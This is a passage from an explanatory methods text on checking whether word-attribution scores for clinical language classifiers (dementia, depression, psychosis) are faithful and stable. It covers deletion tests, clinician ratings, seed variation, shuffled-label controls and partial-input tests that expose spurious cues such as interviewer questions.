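Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ran deletion and insertion tests on the words with the highest positive scores. They recorded how far the probability of dementia fell during deletion and rose during insertion, so faithful scores should produce positive numbers in both tests. The table shows the average changes when they masked or restored 5, 20 or 50 percent of the words:

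| Model | Deletion: 5% | 20% | 50% | Insertion: 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based model | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Prompted classifier | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

For the prompt-based model, masking the words that supposedly supported a dementia prediction hardly changed the prediction, and restoring them made the model less likely to predict dementia. The published word lists come from this model, so the high score for "okay" is weak evidence that the model relied on it.

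The two classifiers did better, with positive results throughout, but their deletion effects were small and varied between seeds by about as much as their average size. The study also reports no comparison with randomly chosen words. The insertion results are hard to interpret because, by the paper's definitions, restoring the masked words would recreate the original transcript, and both tests would give the same number. The numbers differ, so the insertion test probably started with more of the text masked.

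The wording of the template can't explain the prompt-based model's poor results, because the prompted classifier read the same template. The researchers suspect that filling the gap combines the transcript, the template and the possible label words in ways that scores for single words do not capture. The model did represent the diagnosis at the gap. A simple classifier trained on its final representation of the mask token reached a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the representation that the ordinary classifier uses. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the two classes.)

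The researchers also ranked words by absolute score and masked the top half. This raised the probability of dementia in all three models, by 0.33 for the ordinary classifier. This may be because the strongest words mostly count against dementia, as "okay" does, or because a transcript with half its words missing resembles the speech of someone who conveys little information.

### Blind ratings and reading in context

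Even when the scores pass these tests, clinicians should judge whether the highest-scoring words reflect the illness. They should do this without seeing the scores, which could bias them. The analyst can mix these words with low-scoring words of similar frequency and shuffle the list. Two or more clinicians then independently say whether they expect patients to use each word more often than healthy people do, less often or about as often, or whether they cannot tell. If they find the low-scoring words as meaningful as the high-scoring ones, their ratings do not support the model.

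*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) used a similar procedure for models that read patients' measurements over time. Four specialists compared pairs of explanations for 50 cases in random order, without knowing which method had produced each explanation. They had to lock in their ratings of clinical reasoning and usefulness before seeing the source analyses. Their majority votes clearly favored one method overall, but agreement on single cases depended heavily on each rater's habits, such as how readily they declared a tie.

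Measuring agreement between raters is therefore useful. Suppose two clinicians sort 30 words and agree on 20, when chance alone would produce 12 agreements. Cohen's kappa divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (20 − 12) / (30 − 12) = 0.44. This moderate agreement suggests that many of the words have no clear clinical meaning.

Wang and colleagues had three crowd workers judge whether each word determined the sentiment of a review. They tried offering "unsure" as an answer, but most people did not choose it. Agreement was good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72. Most readers know that "Spielberg" doesn't make a review positive, but few could say what "guess" means for a diagnosis. Clinicians may need encouragement to answer "cannot tell", such as a prompt asking what evidence would settle the question.

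Raters also need to see the words in context. Şerbetci and colleagues found it laborious to judge phrases out of context and suggest displaying the passages they come from. Wang and colleagues compared judgments of 25 words based on five sample sentences with judgments based on every sentence, and the two sets of judgments agreed 84 percent of the time. In a small clinical dataset, raters can read every use of a word, with the diagnosis hidden. The 12 uses of "okay" might be replies to the interviewer or a way of ending the description. "Laughing" might describe the girl in the picture, or it might be a transcriber's note about the speaker.

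### "Uh" and the published markers

The analyst can also compare a word's direction with published research on the illness. The review *Noninvasive automatic detection of Alzheimer's disease from spontaneous speech* describes a finding that people with Alzheimer's disease tended to say "uh", "well" and "oh" more than healthy people, and "um" less. The prompt-based model's score for "well" fits this finding, but its score for "uh" is in the opposite direction.

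However, Yuan's finding in *Pauses for Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* is based on the ADReSS transcripts. If a transcriber noted "uh" more carefully for one group, that habit would affect both the published marker and any model trained on the same data. An analyst therefore needs to check which data a marker comes from before treating it as independent support.

Research on other speakers also links "uh" to cognitive decline. The University of Miami's *Post-Pause Speech Patterns Help Detect Mild Cognitive Impairment* reports that people with mild cognitive impairment, which can precede dementia, used significantly more filled pauses than healthy people, especially "uh". Delays in retrieving words could plausibly explain this link. *The Use of Filled Pauses Across Multiple Discourse Contexts* describes "uh" as a sign of a short delay while a speaker retrieves a word, and "um" as more of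 a signal to the listener.

But the evidence on pauses is mixed. *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis* cites a study in which 15 people with mild cognitive impairment did not pause more often overall than 15 controls, although their pauses between phrases were longer and more frequent. The direction of the difference can also depend on the illness. *Deeper insight into speech characteristics of patients at ultra-high risk* reports that patients with schizophrenia use fewer filled pauses than healthy people.

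The negative score for "uh" may be unfaithful, as the deletion and insertion tests suggest. It may also arise because the transcribers recorded more of the controls' hesitations, or because the controls talked longer and so hesitated more often in total. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde decline to interpret "uh" as evidence against dementia, and "cannot tell" is the right category for now. Comparing how often each group says "uh" per hundred words would at least remove the effect of length.

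### Naming or missing an object

Words for things in the picture are hard to judge because what a speaker names, or fails to name, can be a symptom. *The Discourse Profile in Corticobasal Syndrome* summarises research showing that people with Alzheimer's disease give fewer information units, which are correct, non-redundant pieces of information about the picture.

The negative scores for "lid", "cabinets" and "curtains" fit this research, because a speaker who mentions them is describing the scene in detail. When a patient leaves out the lid, it affects the prediction only because the transcript lacks a word that would have lowered the probability of dementia.

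Even if giving details is a real sign of health, the model's reliance on particular details may be due to chance. Only seven test speakers said "lid", and five said "cabinets". The analyst can count how many objects each person names and check whether "lid" still separates the groups among people with similar totals. With so few speakers, this comparison can rule out only a very strong effect.

"Reach" and "cookies" are harder to explain, since people ordinarily mention the cookies when describing this picture. Patients might concentrate on the most obvious part of the scene, but SHAP gives "cookies" the opposite score, which is a reason not to rely on that explanation.

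A picture word can also be valid for only one task. Naming the lid may reflect intact language in this test, but it will not help in a conversation about health. Such words belong in the list as possible markers for this picture, with a note not to expect them to work elsewhere.

### Words that sound clinical

Words that sound clinical need as much scrutiny as odd ones. In *On the interface between linguistics, computer science and psychiatry*, Miranda e Silva, Rodrigues and Vital Brazil (2026) fine-tuned BERT to recognise Reddit posts by people who said they had schizophrenia. Half of the 31,278 posts came from 183 such users, and the model was 70 percent accurate. The researchers had excluded most mental-health forums but kept one medical forum to check for words that reveal the diagnosis. Among that forum's 18 posts, the model was more likely to correctly classify a post as schizophrenia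 if it mentioned schizophrenia, psychosis or drugs such as olanzapine.

The researchers call this check exploratory because it used so few posts, but it illustrates the risk. A clinician would accept "olanzapine" as relevant to schizophrenia, but the word usually reveals a past diagnosis, as the interviewer's question about therapy does in DAIC-WOZ. Raters should therefore judge both whether each word is associated with the illness (yes for "olanzapine") and whether an undiagnosed patient would also use it more often (no for "olanzapine").

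Clinicians often like explanations that match their own reasoning. In the survey *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 14 participants said they liked highlighted words in hospital admission notes for this reason, and one praised the highlighting of "intubated" and "unresponsive". This match may discourage people from looking further, especially if someone has already filtered the words, as Miok and colleagues did when they removed function words and were left with medical terms.

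### What clinicians preferred in CHiRPE

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, asked clinicians which kinds of explanation they found easiest to interpret. Their system estimates whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. It divides an interview into 15 symptom groups, such as suspiciousness, and a language model summarizes each part in the third person. A fine-tuned BERT model then classifies the summaries, and SHAP scores their words. The data are 943 transcripts from 581 people at 24 clinics.

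Twenty-eight clinical experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants, rated seven formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable):

| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar plot of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with highlighted words | 2.50 |
| Bar plot of symptom groups | 3.71 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
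| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Symptom plot with a written summary | 4.32 |

The experts clearly preferred sentences and summaries to word scores, although the differences among the four highest-rated formats were not statistically significant. Some also asked in written comments for shorter text or a table of symptoms. These results are useful for designing a report that clinicians will read.

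The experts rated how understandable the explanations were. The study did not test whether the classifier's predictions depended on the content of those explanations, so the ratings do not show that the preferred formats are more faithful. A second language model wrote the narrative summaries from passages with high SHAP scores, adding neighbouring sentences and a quotation. In an automatic check, 6.76 percent of the statements in these summaries contradicted the source text. But a summary can be accurate about the patient and still emphasise something that did not affect the classifier's prediction.

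The first rewriting step also changes what the scores describe, because the classifier receives the language model's words instead of the patient's. An "um" will usually disappear before SHAP can score it. This could remove some transcription artefacts, but it also removes evidence about how the patient speaks. The language model is instructed to summarise both the questions and the answers, so its summary could still contain a cue from the interviewer.

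Grouping scores by symptom could make such a cue harder to spot. If the classifier relied on an interviewer's follow-up question in the section on suspiciousness, the symptom plot would show a long bar for suspiciousness, and a clinician might take this as evidence of the patient's symptoms. An analyst looking for spurious cues still needs the individual word scores, even if clinicians receive a summary.

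## Repeating the analysis with other seeds and other patients

A ranked list of words comes from one batch of explanations, a few training runs and one group of patients. Another batch, other runs or other patients might have put different words at the top. The analyst should measure these effects separately because they have different remedies:

| What varies | What the analyst repeats | What reduces the variation |
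|---|---|---|
| The random samples that LIME and SHAP draw | The explanation, with the same model | More samples, or a method that uses none |
| The seed of the training run | The fine-tuning, with the same patients | Averaging over more runs |
| The patients in the dataset | The fine-tuning, with some patients left out | Recruiting more patients |

The explanation method's own sampling is probably the smallest problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared the effect of this sampling with the effect of retraining, using a table of 30 measurements of breast tumours. They explained one small neural network 20 times with SHAP and checked which pairs of measurements often changed places in the ranking. About 11 percent of the pairs did, falling to 4 percent when SHAP used four times as many background examples. When they trained 20 networks with different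 seeds, 87 percent of the pairs often changed places.

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) measured this sampling error in *More Than Words* by explaining the same model's prediction for the same text several times. For each pair of explanations, they divided the number of words in both top lists by the number in either list, then took the median over all pairs. Scores for whole sentences varied less than scores for words, but a sentence's score does not show which of its words the model used.

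### Why equally accurate models use different words

During fine-tuning, each transcript changes the model in proportion to the model's remaining error on it. If the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to dementia for a patient who has it, the error is 0.50. At a probability of 0.98, the error is only 0.02.

Suppose this patient says "um", "thing" and "curtains". The model can reduce the error by learning to associate any of these words with dementia. If it learns "um" first, the error soon becomes so small that the transcript hardly pushes the model to learn the other two. The seed sets the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the transcripts, which partly determine which word the model learns first. A transcript from another patient with dementia who said "curtains" but not "um" would still push the model to learn "curtains", but a small dataset may not have one.

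A model's accuracy does not show which word it learned to rely on. Over five seeds, the accuracy of Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's prompt-based dementia model had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, which is less than the change from misclassifying one more of the 48 test transcripts, but its word scores varied far more.

When Devlin and colleagues introduced BERT in 2018, they noted that fine-tuning its larger version on small datasets sometimes went badly. They repeated the fine-tuning several times, each time with new starting weights for the classification layer and a new order of examples, and kept the run that did best on validation data. This discards failed runs, but when several runs do equally well, the cues the chosen model relies on still depend on chance.

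### What happens to the scores after retraining

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) is an early test of this problem. They fine-tuned BERT and three related models twice on each of four datasets, changing only the starting weights of the layers on top of the pretrained model. The two versions agreed on 88 to 98 percent of their predictions. For texts where both versions predicted the same label, they compared the quarter of tokens ranked most important in each version. The average overlap was 56 percent for Integrated Gradients, 65 percent for SHAP and 68 percent for the plain gradient. Two lists of five words that share four have an overlap of 67 percent.

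For some texts, the overlap was much lower. Both versions of one model correctly classified a sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, but their lists of six tokens shared only "at" and "yarn".

High overlap can also be misleading. The researchers replaced the top layers of a trained model with random ones, which made its predictions useless, and compared its explanations with those of the intact model. For the plain gradient, the overlap was 69 percent, as high as the overlap between two trained models. Much of the agreement between seeds therefore came from the method or the lower layers rather than from what the top layers had learned. SHAP did better, with an overlap of only 29 percent.

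Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) used many more seeds in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, 200 times on the same 8,000 newspaper articles to separate news from opinion. The models were 93.1 to 96.6 percent accurate. For two short texts that all the models under comparison classified as news, the correlation between word scores from different runs was only about 0.15 for one and 0.39 for the other. Comparing only models with nearly equal accuracy hardly changed these correlations. For one correctly classified article, high scores went mainly to punctuation and conjunctions in two runs, but to nouns such as "parties" and "government" in a third.

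The researchers also tried logistic regression, a much simpler model, on 19 language features. It reached the same solution every time, so its explanations did not depend on the seed, but it was only 88.9 percent accurate. A clinical analyst could also use a simple model like this to avoid variation between seeds, although its scores would still change with other patients.

These studies had far more data than most clinical ones. The datasets in the 2021 study ranged from 4,846 to 397,907 texts, while the dementia model had 213 training transcripts. The average overlap for SHAP rose from 58 percent on the smallest dataset to 72 percent on the largest, which suggests that explanations of models trained on small clinical datasets may be even less stable. But the datasets also differed in text length and number of labels, so the effect of size cannot be separated from theirs.

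### A group marked by a missing word

In March 2026, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, examined what makes explanations more or less stable. They fine-tuned 200 models for each task, on datasets of 10,000 texts, and selected models with similar accuracy. They then explained texts on which all these models agreed, using layer-wise relevance propagation. For each text, they measured

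stability = (1/m) × Σ corr(eₖ, ē₋ₖ)

Here m is the number of models, eₖ is the list of word scores from model k, and ē₋ₖ is the average of the other models' lists. Identical explanations have a stability of 1, and random ones have a stability near 0.

This measure gives higher values than comparing two single models because averaging removes much of the noise. If every pair of models has a correlation of r, one model's correlation with the average of many others is about √r. A stability of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two training runs.

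In the simplest task, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. Stability was almost perfect. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so the label depended only on whether "John" was present. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but stability fell to about 0.7 for sentences without "John". No single word in these sentences indicated the label, so the scores spread over irrelevant words, with slightly higher averages at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

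The same thing could happen in a dementia dataset. If a transcriber wrote down "um" only for patients, the absence of "um" would identify the controls. A model could use this cue in every run, even though the explanations for controls highlighted different harmless words each time. The analyst should therefore measure stability separately for patients and controls. If the explanations are much less stable for one group, it makes sense to look for a marker in the other group's transcripts.

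The task affected stability even more than the class did. Explanations were more stable for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts (99.8 percent accuracy) than for models that separated French news from opinion (about 96 percent). Loncour and colleagues suspect that the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary explains this, but the texts also differed in length and language. Dementia is harder to recognise than either, so explanation scores for dementia models may not be stable.

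### When no ranking can be right for every run

Some instability is unavoidable. Caraker and colleagues prove that when equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, suppose one training run relies more on "curtains" and another relies more on "window". A faithful ranking must put "curtains" first for the first run and "window" first for the second. A stable ranking must use the same order for both, and a complete ranking must put one of the words first.

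Two features have to be similarly important, as well as correlated, to change places often between training runs. In the tumour data, the largest perimeter and the largest area had a correlation of 0.98 and changed places in 48 percent of comparisons between runs. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and it changed places in only 2 percent. A dataset of loans had several correlated pairs, but none were unstable.

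The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for language models is also preliminary. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 2,000 film reviews with five seeds. Only 14.5 percent of neighbouring token pairs often changed places, and this test used attention weights instead of SHAP or Integrated Gradients. The theorem therefore does not show that most word rankings are arbitrary.

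One proposal is to average the scores over many models and report a tie when two features remain too close to separate. In simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced reversals to below 1 percent. For the tumours' perimeter and area, averages of 25 models still disagreed about 30 percent of the time. An analyst who finds such a tie between "curtains" and "window" should report them as a single cue and score them together.

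### Five seeds of the dementia model

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde report how much each word's average score varied over their five seeds. This is enough to calculate a 95 percent interval:

mean ± t × SD / √n

Here SD is the standard deviation over the seeds, n is the number of seeds, and t is 2.78 for five seeds. The table shows the results for five words:

| Word | Test speakers who use it | Mean score | SD over seeds | 95% interval |
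|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach | 8 | +0.254 | 0.190 | 0.02 to 0.49 |
| cookies | 21 | +0.113 | 0.191 | −0.12 to 0.35 |
| well | 21 | +0.072 | 0.030 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| uh | 41 | −0.078 | 0.024 | −0.11 to −0.05 |
| okay | 12 | −0.518 | 0.372 | −0.98 to −0.06 |

"Reach" has the highest positive score of any word, but its true average over many seeds could be close to zero or twice that score. "Cookies" might not push predictions towards dementia at all. "Well" has a much lower score than "reach", but its direction is more certain. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a new training run would give a negative average to "cookies" about 28 percent of the time, to "reach" 9 percent of the time and to "well" less than 1 percent of the time.

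Of the 20 words in the published lists, six have intervals that include zero: "out", "cookies", "quiet", "by", "cabinets" and "xx". The other 14 intervals somewhat overstate the evidence for an effect, because the lists contain only the words with the most extreme averages among 163. If no word had a consistent effect, about eight of the 163 intervals would still exclude zero by chance.

Two seeds are too few for this calculation. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, suspected that the seed could heavily influence SHAP scores and trained each model a second time. A second run can reveal a disagreement but gives little information about its size, because t is 12.7 for two runs.

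The number of runs an analyst needs depends on the question. Caraker and colleagues give a formula for keeping the chance of a wrong order at about 5 percent:

runs needed = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference between two average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference over runs. The formula also works for the direction of one word's score, with Δ as the distance from zero. Eight runs would be enough to determine the direction of "cookies". Determining whether "reach" ranks above "something" (mean 0.183, standard deviation 0.095) would take about 24 runs if the two scores vary independently.

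These intervals don't include the variation between patients, because all five runs used the same training transcripts and all the explanations came from the same 48 test transcripts. With 100 seeds and the same standard deviation, the interval for "reach" would shrink to about 0.22 to 0.29, but it would still be based on only eight speakers.

### Leaving out and resampling patients

A quick check, which needs no retraining, is to recalculate a word's average score leaving out one speaker at a time. Suppose the eight people who say "reach" have average scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. The mean is 0.25, but it falls to 0.16 without the first speaker. The analyst should read that speaker's transcript before saying anything about patients in general.

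Another useful check is to leave out the training patients who use the word, one at a time, and fine-tune the model again each time. A large drop in the word's score would suggest that the model learned the cue mainly from the missing patient. A single new run is not enough to show this, because the score has a standard deviation of 0.19 over seeds. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of 0.27 even if leaving out the patient has no effect. Averaging five runs with the patient and five without would reduce this to 0.12.

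To estimate the variation from the whole group of training patients, the analyst can draw many smaller samples from it. For ADReSS, each sample might contain 43 of the 54 patients and 43 of the 54 controls. In datasets with repeat sessions, all the recordings of one person must stay together. The analyst fine-tunes the model several times on each sample, always explains the same test transcripts, and separates the two sources of variation:

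patient variance = variance of the sample averages − seed variance / K

K is the number of seeds per sample, and the seed variance is the average variance between runs on the same sample. Suppose there are ten samples with five seeds each. The samples' average scores for "reach" have a standard deviation of 0.12, and runs on the same sample have a standard deviation of 0.19. The patient variance is then 0.0144 − 0.0361/5, or about 0.0072, which gives a standard deviation of 0.085.

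The standard deviation of 0.085 is too low for a newly recruited group, because any two of these samples share most of their patients. For a simple average, leaving out a fifth of the patients gives about half the standard deviation of entirely new samples, so 0.085 would become 0.17. This correction is rough because fine-tuning is less predictable than averaging. Still, a score of 0.25 with an uncertainty of 0.17 would be weak evidence, and more seeds would not reduce that uncertainty.

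Caraker and colleagues also found that the choice of training examples can matter about as much as randomness in training. They trained 50 tree-based models on different 80 percent samples with a fixed seed and found 45 unstable pairs of features. When they varied only the seed, they found 67 unstable pairs. The models trained on different samples still shared most of their training data, so the comparison probably understates the effect of new data.

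Retraining this many times is practical for a model the size of BERT. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained three models with five seeds each and ran all their analyses in about two and a half hours on a laptop. At that rate, the 50 runs in the example would take less than nine hours.

### A control with shuffled diagnoses

Retraining shows how much a word's score varies, but not how high it would be if the words were unrelated to diagnosis. To estimate this, the analyst can shuffle the diagnoses among the training participants, fine-tune a new model with the same settings, and compute the word scores as before. The model will still fit chance associations, and the scoring method will still give higher scores to certain words or positions. If "okay" also ranks near the top after shuffling, its high rank in the real analysis is weak evidence that it helps separate patients from controls.

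One shuffled model is not enough, since a single shuffle may link "okay" with one group by chance. With 19 shuffles, a word that scores higher in the real model than in all the shuffled ones has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. This p-value holds only for a word the analyst chose in advance. If the analyst searches the whole list, a word's real score should exceed the highest score of any word in each shuffled model. If the real score is averaged over five seeds, each shuffled score should be too.

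Models trained on shuffled labels may also be less confident about the test transcripts, which makes all their scores smaller. Words would then look important in the model trained on the real labels just because that model is more confident. Dividing each score by the sum of the absolute scores in its transcript helps avoid this problem.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used shuffled diagnoses only to check the simple classifier they had trained on the mask token's representation. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.47. They did not recompute the word scores with shuffled diagnoses, so we don't know how high "reach" or "okay" would have scored by chance.

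### What an unstable score means

A word's score may vary between runs because of noise or because the models learned different cues. Suppose one of five models relies heavily on "um", which scores 0.50 in that model and zero in the other four. The average is 0.10, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.38. An analyst who looked only at this interval would probably dismiss "um", even though one model depends on it.

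Deleting the word from the test transcripts helps tell these cases apart. If removing "um" changes the predictions of the model with the high score much more than those of the other models, the models really differ. If it changes none of them more than removing a harmless word would, the high score is probably noise. The test should also cover groups of words that the same people use.

The analyst should also look at each run's list before averaging. If one run relies on "um", another on "curtains" and a third on "okay", the average for each word may be low even though all three models use spurious cues. This would suggest that the dataset contains many such cues and that which one a model learns is almost random. If a clinic plans to use one particular model, that model's list matters most, because an average over other runs describes what the training procedure tends to learn, and the clinic's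 model may be an exception.

A spurious cue can still have a stable score. The score for "uh" varied little over the five seeds, and it might also remain stable under resampling. But if the cue comes from a transcriber's habit, every sample from the dataset will contain it.

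## Confirming a suspected cue by withholding text and changing the data source

Because a spurious cue can have a stable score, confirming one takes evidence that does not depend on attribution scores. Suppose an analyst suspects that a dementia classifier relies on "um". Four tests can help:

| Test | Result that points to "um" | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "um" from every test transcript | Predictions change more than after removing equally common harmless words | Whether "um" is a symptom |
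| Add "um" to transcripts of controls who did not say it | The probability of dementia rises more than after adding a harmless word | How much "um" matters in real transcripts |
| Train a new model on the fillers alone | The new model separates patients from controls | Whether the original model uses the fillers |
| Test the model on transcripts from another clinic | The model does worse there, and removing "um" narrows the gap | Whether the clinics differ in other ways that matter |

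Removing or adding a word tests how the model responds to that word, while training on only one part of the text tests how well that part predicts the label in the dataset. Data from another clinic come closest to showing whether "um" is a symptom, since a symptom should recur there, whereas one transcriber's habit should not.

### Removing alcohol from patients' notes

The analyst chooses a suspected cue in advance and removes it everywhere. Unlike in a deletion test, the result therefore does not depend on the scoring method. It is best to remove possible substitutes, such as "um", "uh" and "er", together. Replacing a longer cue is often better than removing it. For example, an analyst who suspects the question "Do you still go to therapy now?" could keep the interview intact by swapping it for a question of similar length that both groups hear.

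Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, removed words from the part of hospital notes that describes a patient's habits and living situation. Language models had to decide whether each patient used drugs now, had used them in the past, or neither. The researchers suspected that the models inferred drug use from mentions of alcohol or smoking. They therefore took the notes that record no drug use and measured how often the models reported it anyway:

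| Model | Patients | Original notes | Without alcohol mentions | Without smoking mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, not fine-tuned | Drinkers | 66.2% | 55.2% | 64.1% |
| | Others | 28.8% | 25.2% | 23.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | Drinkers | 32.4% | 26.9% | 33.1% |
| | Others | 12.2% | 12.2% | 8.1% |

Both models made far more of these errors for drinkers, but the word "alcohol" may not be the cause, because drinkers' notes may differ in other ways. The removal test is stronger evidence because it changes only the suspected words, and it reduced the errors for drinkers in both models.

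Removing the alcohol mentions closed only about a quarter of the fine-tuned model's gap between drinkers and others. Some of the remaining gap may come from smoking mentions, which can stand in for alcohol mentions because many of the drinkers also smoked. The study reports no test that removed both.

We can infer from the percentages that there were 145 drinkers without drug use, and that the fine-tuned model's errors fell from 47 to 39. If removing the text corrected eight predictions and made none wrong, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. If it corrected 12 and made four wrong, the probability would be about 8 percent. Analysts should therefore report how many predictions changed in each direction.

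Removing text can also introduce errors. When the larger model had three worked examples in its prompt, removing alcohol mentions raised its error rate for non-drinkers from 11.7 to 16.2 percent. These notes often state that the patient does not drink, which may have helped the model conclude that the patient did not use drugs either.

### Adding "chest examination" to radiology notes

Adding a cue tests whether it can change a prediction by itself. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) did this with a classifier that decided whether a chest X-ray note reported any disease. The classifier used a pretrained language model to turn each note into a list of numbers, followed by a single trained layer. The language model can also turn a short phrase into a list of numbers, so the researchers could check which phrases most resembled the trained weights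 for each label. "Chest examination" and "chest radiograph" stood out for the label "no finding".

Training notes about sick patients name the disease, while those about healthy patients often mention only that the examination showed no problems. This may be why the phrase predicts health, even though doctors examine the chests of sick people too.

The researchers then added "chest examination" to every note, which does not change the correct label. The classifier correctly identified 2.1 percent more of the notes without disease and 2.2 percent fewer of the notes with disease, so the phrase had made it more likely to answer "no finding" without making it better at recognising healthy patients. It also answered "no finding" for an invented sentence in which both a chest examination and a radiograph "found signs of disease".

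The invented sentence shows a striking error, but it is only one example, and the average effect was small. The study also reports no comparison with neutral phrases of the same length, which might also shift the predictions slightly.

### Training on one part of the text

A partial-input test measures how well one part of the text predicts the label without the rest. In the procedure that Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, a researcher cuts every training and test example down to that part, then trains a new model on the shortened training set and tests it on the shortened test set. If the part should contain no information about the label but the new model does well, the dataset contains a cue.

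A model's success on partial text does not prove that a model trained on the full text uses the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied this with SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used in the word-count tests. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A model that read only the second sentence was 70 percent accurate, and one that read both was 91 percent accurate.

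They then rewrote the first sentence of 300 SNLI pairs so that the correct answer changed. For example, the second sentence "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a first sentence about a girl walking an ox in a green field, but follows from one about a girl riding an ox through the Sahara. A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept its old answer and always been wrong. The full model was right 76 to 90 percent of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42 percent of the time for the other. It had learned to use both sentences, even though the second alone was often enough to predict the original answer.

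This is only mildly reassuring for clinical work, because SNLI is large enough to contain many examples where the easy cue fails, but a hundred interviews may contain hardly any. The analyst still has to test the full model directly, for example by replacing the interviewer questions suspected of being cues and leaving the patient's answers unchanged.

A dataset may still contain spurious cues even if a model cannot predict the labels from partial input, because some cues appear only when two parts of the text are combined. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each sentence of a pair. The two words together revealed the label, but neither did so alone. They found a similar effect in the real SNLI data. A model that read only the second sentence was 70.1 percent accurate, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised its accuracy to 74.6 percent. In one case,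 the noun was "camera" and the second sentence said that a boy was crying. People in photographs usually smile at the camera, so the model correctly guessed a contradiction.

The same could happen in a clinical interview if the interviewer asks everyone "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" A model that reads both speakers can learn that "yes" right after this question means a past diagnosis. Neither the question nor the word "yes" can separate the groups alone, because everyone is asked the question and people say "yes" in answer to many others.

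### What the interviewer's questions reveal in DAIC-WOZ

Burdisso and colleagues ran partial-input tests on DAIC-WOZ, the collection of depression interviews. A person in another room controls the interviewer, an animated character called Ellie, by choosing among 191 prompts. The researchers trained on 107 interviews, 30 of them with depressed participants, and evaluated on 35, including 12 with depressed participants. They fine-tuned Longformer, a relative of BERT that can read long texts, once on the participants' words and once on Ellie's. They did the same with a graph model, which links words to the interviews that contain them and ignores word order.

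The table shows the macro-F1 scores:

| Model | Participant's words | Interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, whole interview | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Longformer, first half | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Longformer, second half | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Graph model, whole interview | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Both models performed better when the participants' words were removed and only the turns of Ellie, the interviewer, remained. Ellie used 232 distinct words in the training interviews, compared with 5,858 for the participants, so subtle language cannot explain the result. For Longformer, all the useful information in Ellie's turns was in the second half of the interview.

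To find out which questions mattered, the researchers used the graph model, which gives every word a probability of belonging to the depressed group. They treated words with a probability above 0.5 as keywords. The participants' keywords appeared throughout the interviews, while Ellie's were mostly in a short stretch after the midpoint, where she asks about past experiences with mental illness.

In one interview, Ellie's keywords were in only four questions, all from a passage in which she asks how long ago the participant was diagnosed, whether they still go to therapy and why they stopped. The four did not include the opening question, "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" Ellie can ask anyone that question, but her follow-up questions depend on the answer.

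These keywords describe the graph model, not Longformer. The test on half interviews shows that Longformer also relied on a cue in the second half, but it doesn't show that the cue was the same questions. To check this, an analyst could replace only the follow-up questions about diagnosis and therapy in the evaluation interviews and see whether Longformer's predictions change.

Burdisso and colleagues also deliberately exploited the cue. They classified a participant as depressed only if both graph models, one using Ellie's words and the other using the participant's, predicted depression. This raised the macro-F1 to 0.90, then the highest for any text-only model on this dataset. The same rule gave Longformer a score of 0.79, lower than with Ellie's words alone.

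### Three datasets and a reversal

In 2026, Watawana and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, extended the test to two more datasets. E-DAIC is a larger version of DAIC-WOZ with a fully automatic interviewer. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. For DAIC-WOZ, the team reported results on the original 35 interviews, known as the development set, and on a separate test set of 47. These are the macro-F1 scores for Longformer:

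| Dataset | Participant's words | Interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, five-fold cross-validation | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, test set | 0.40 | 0.56 |

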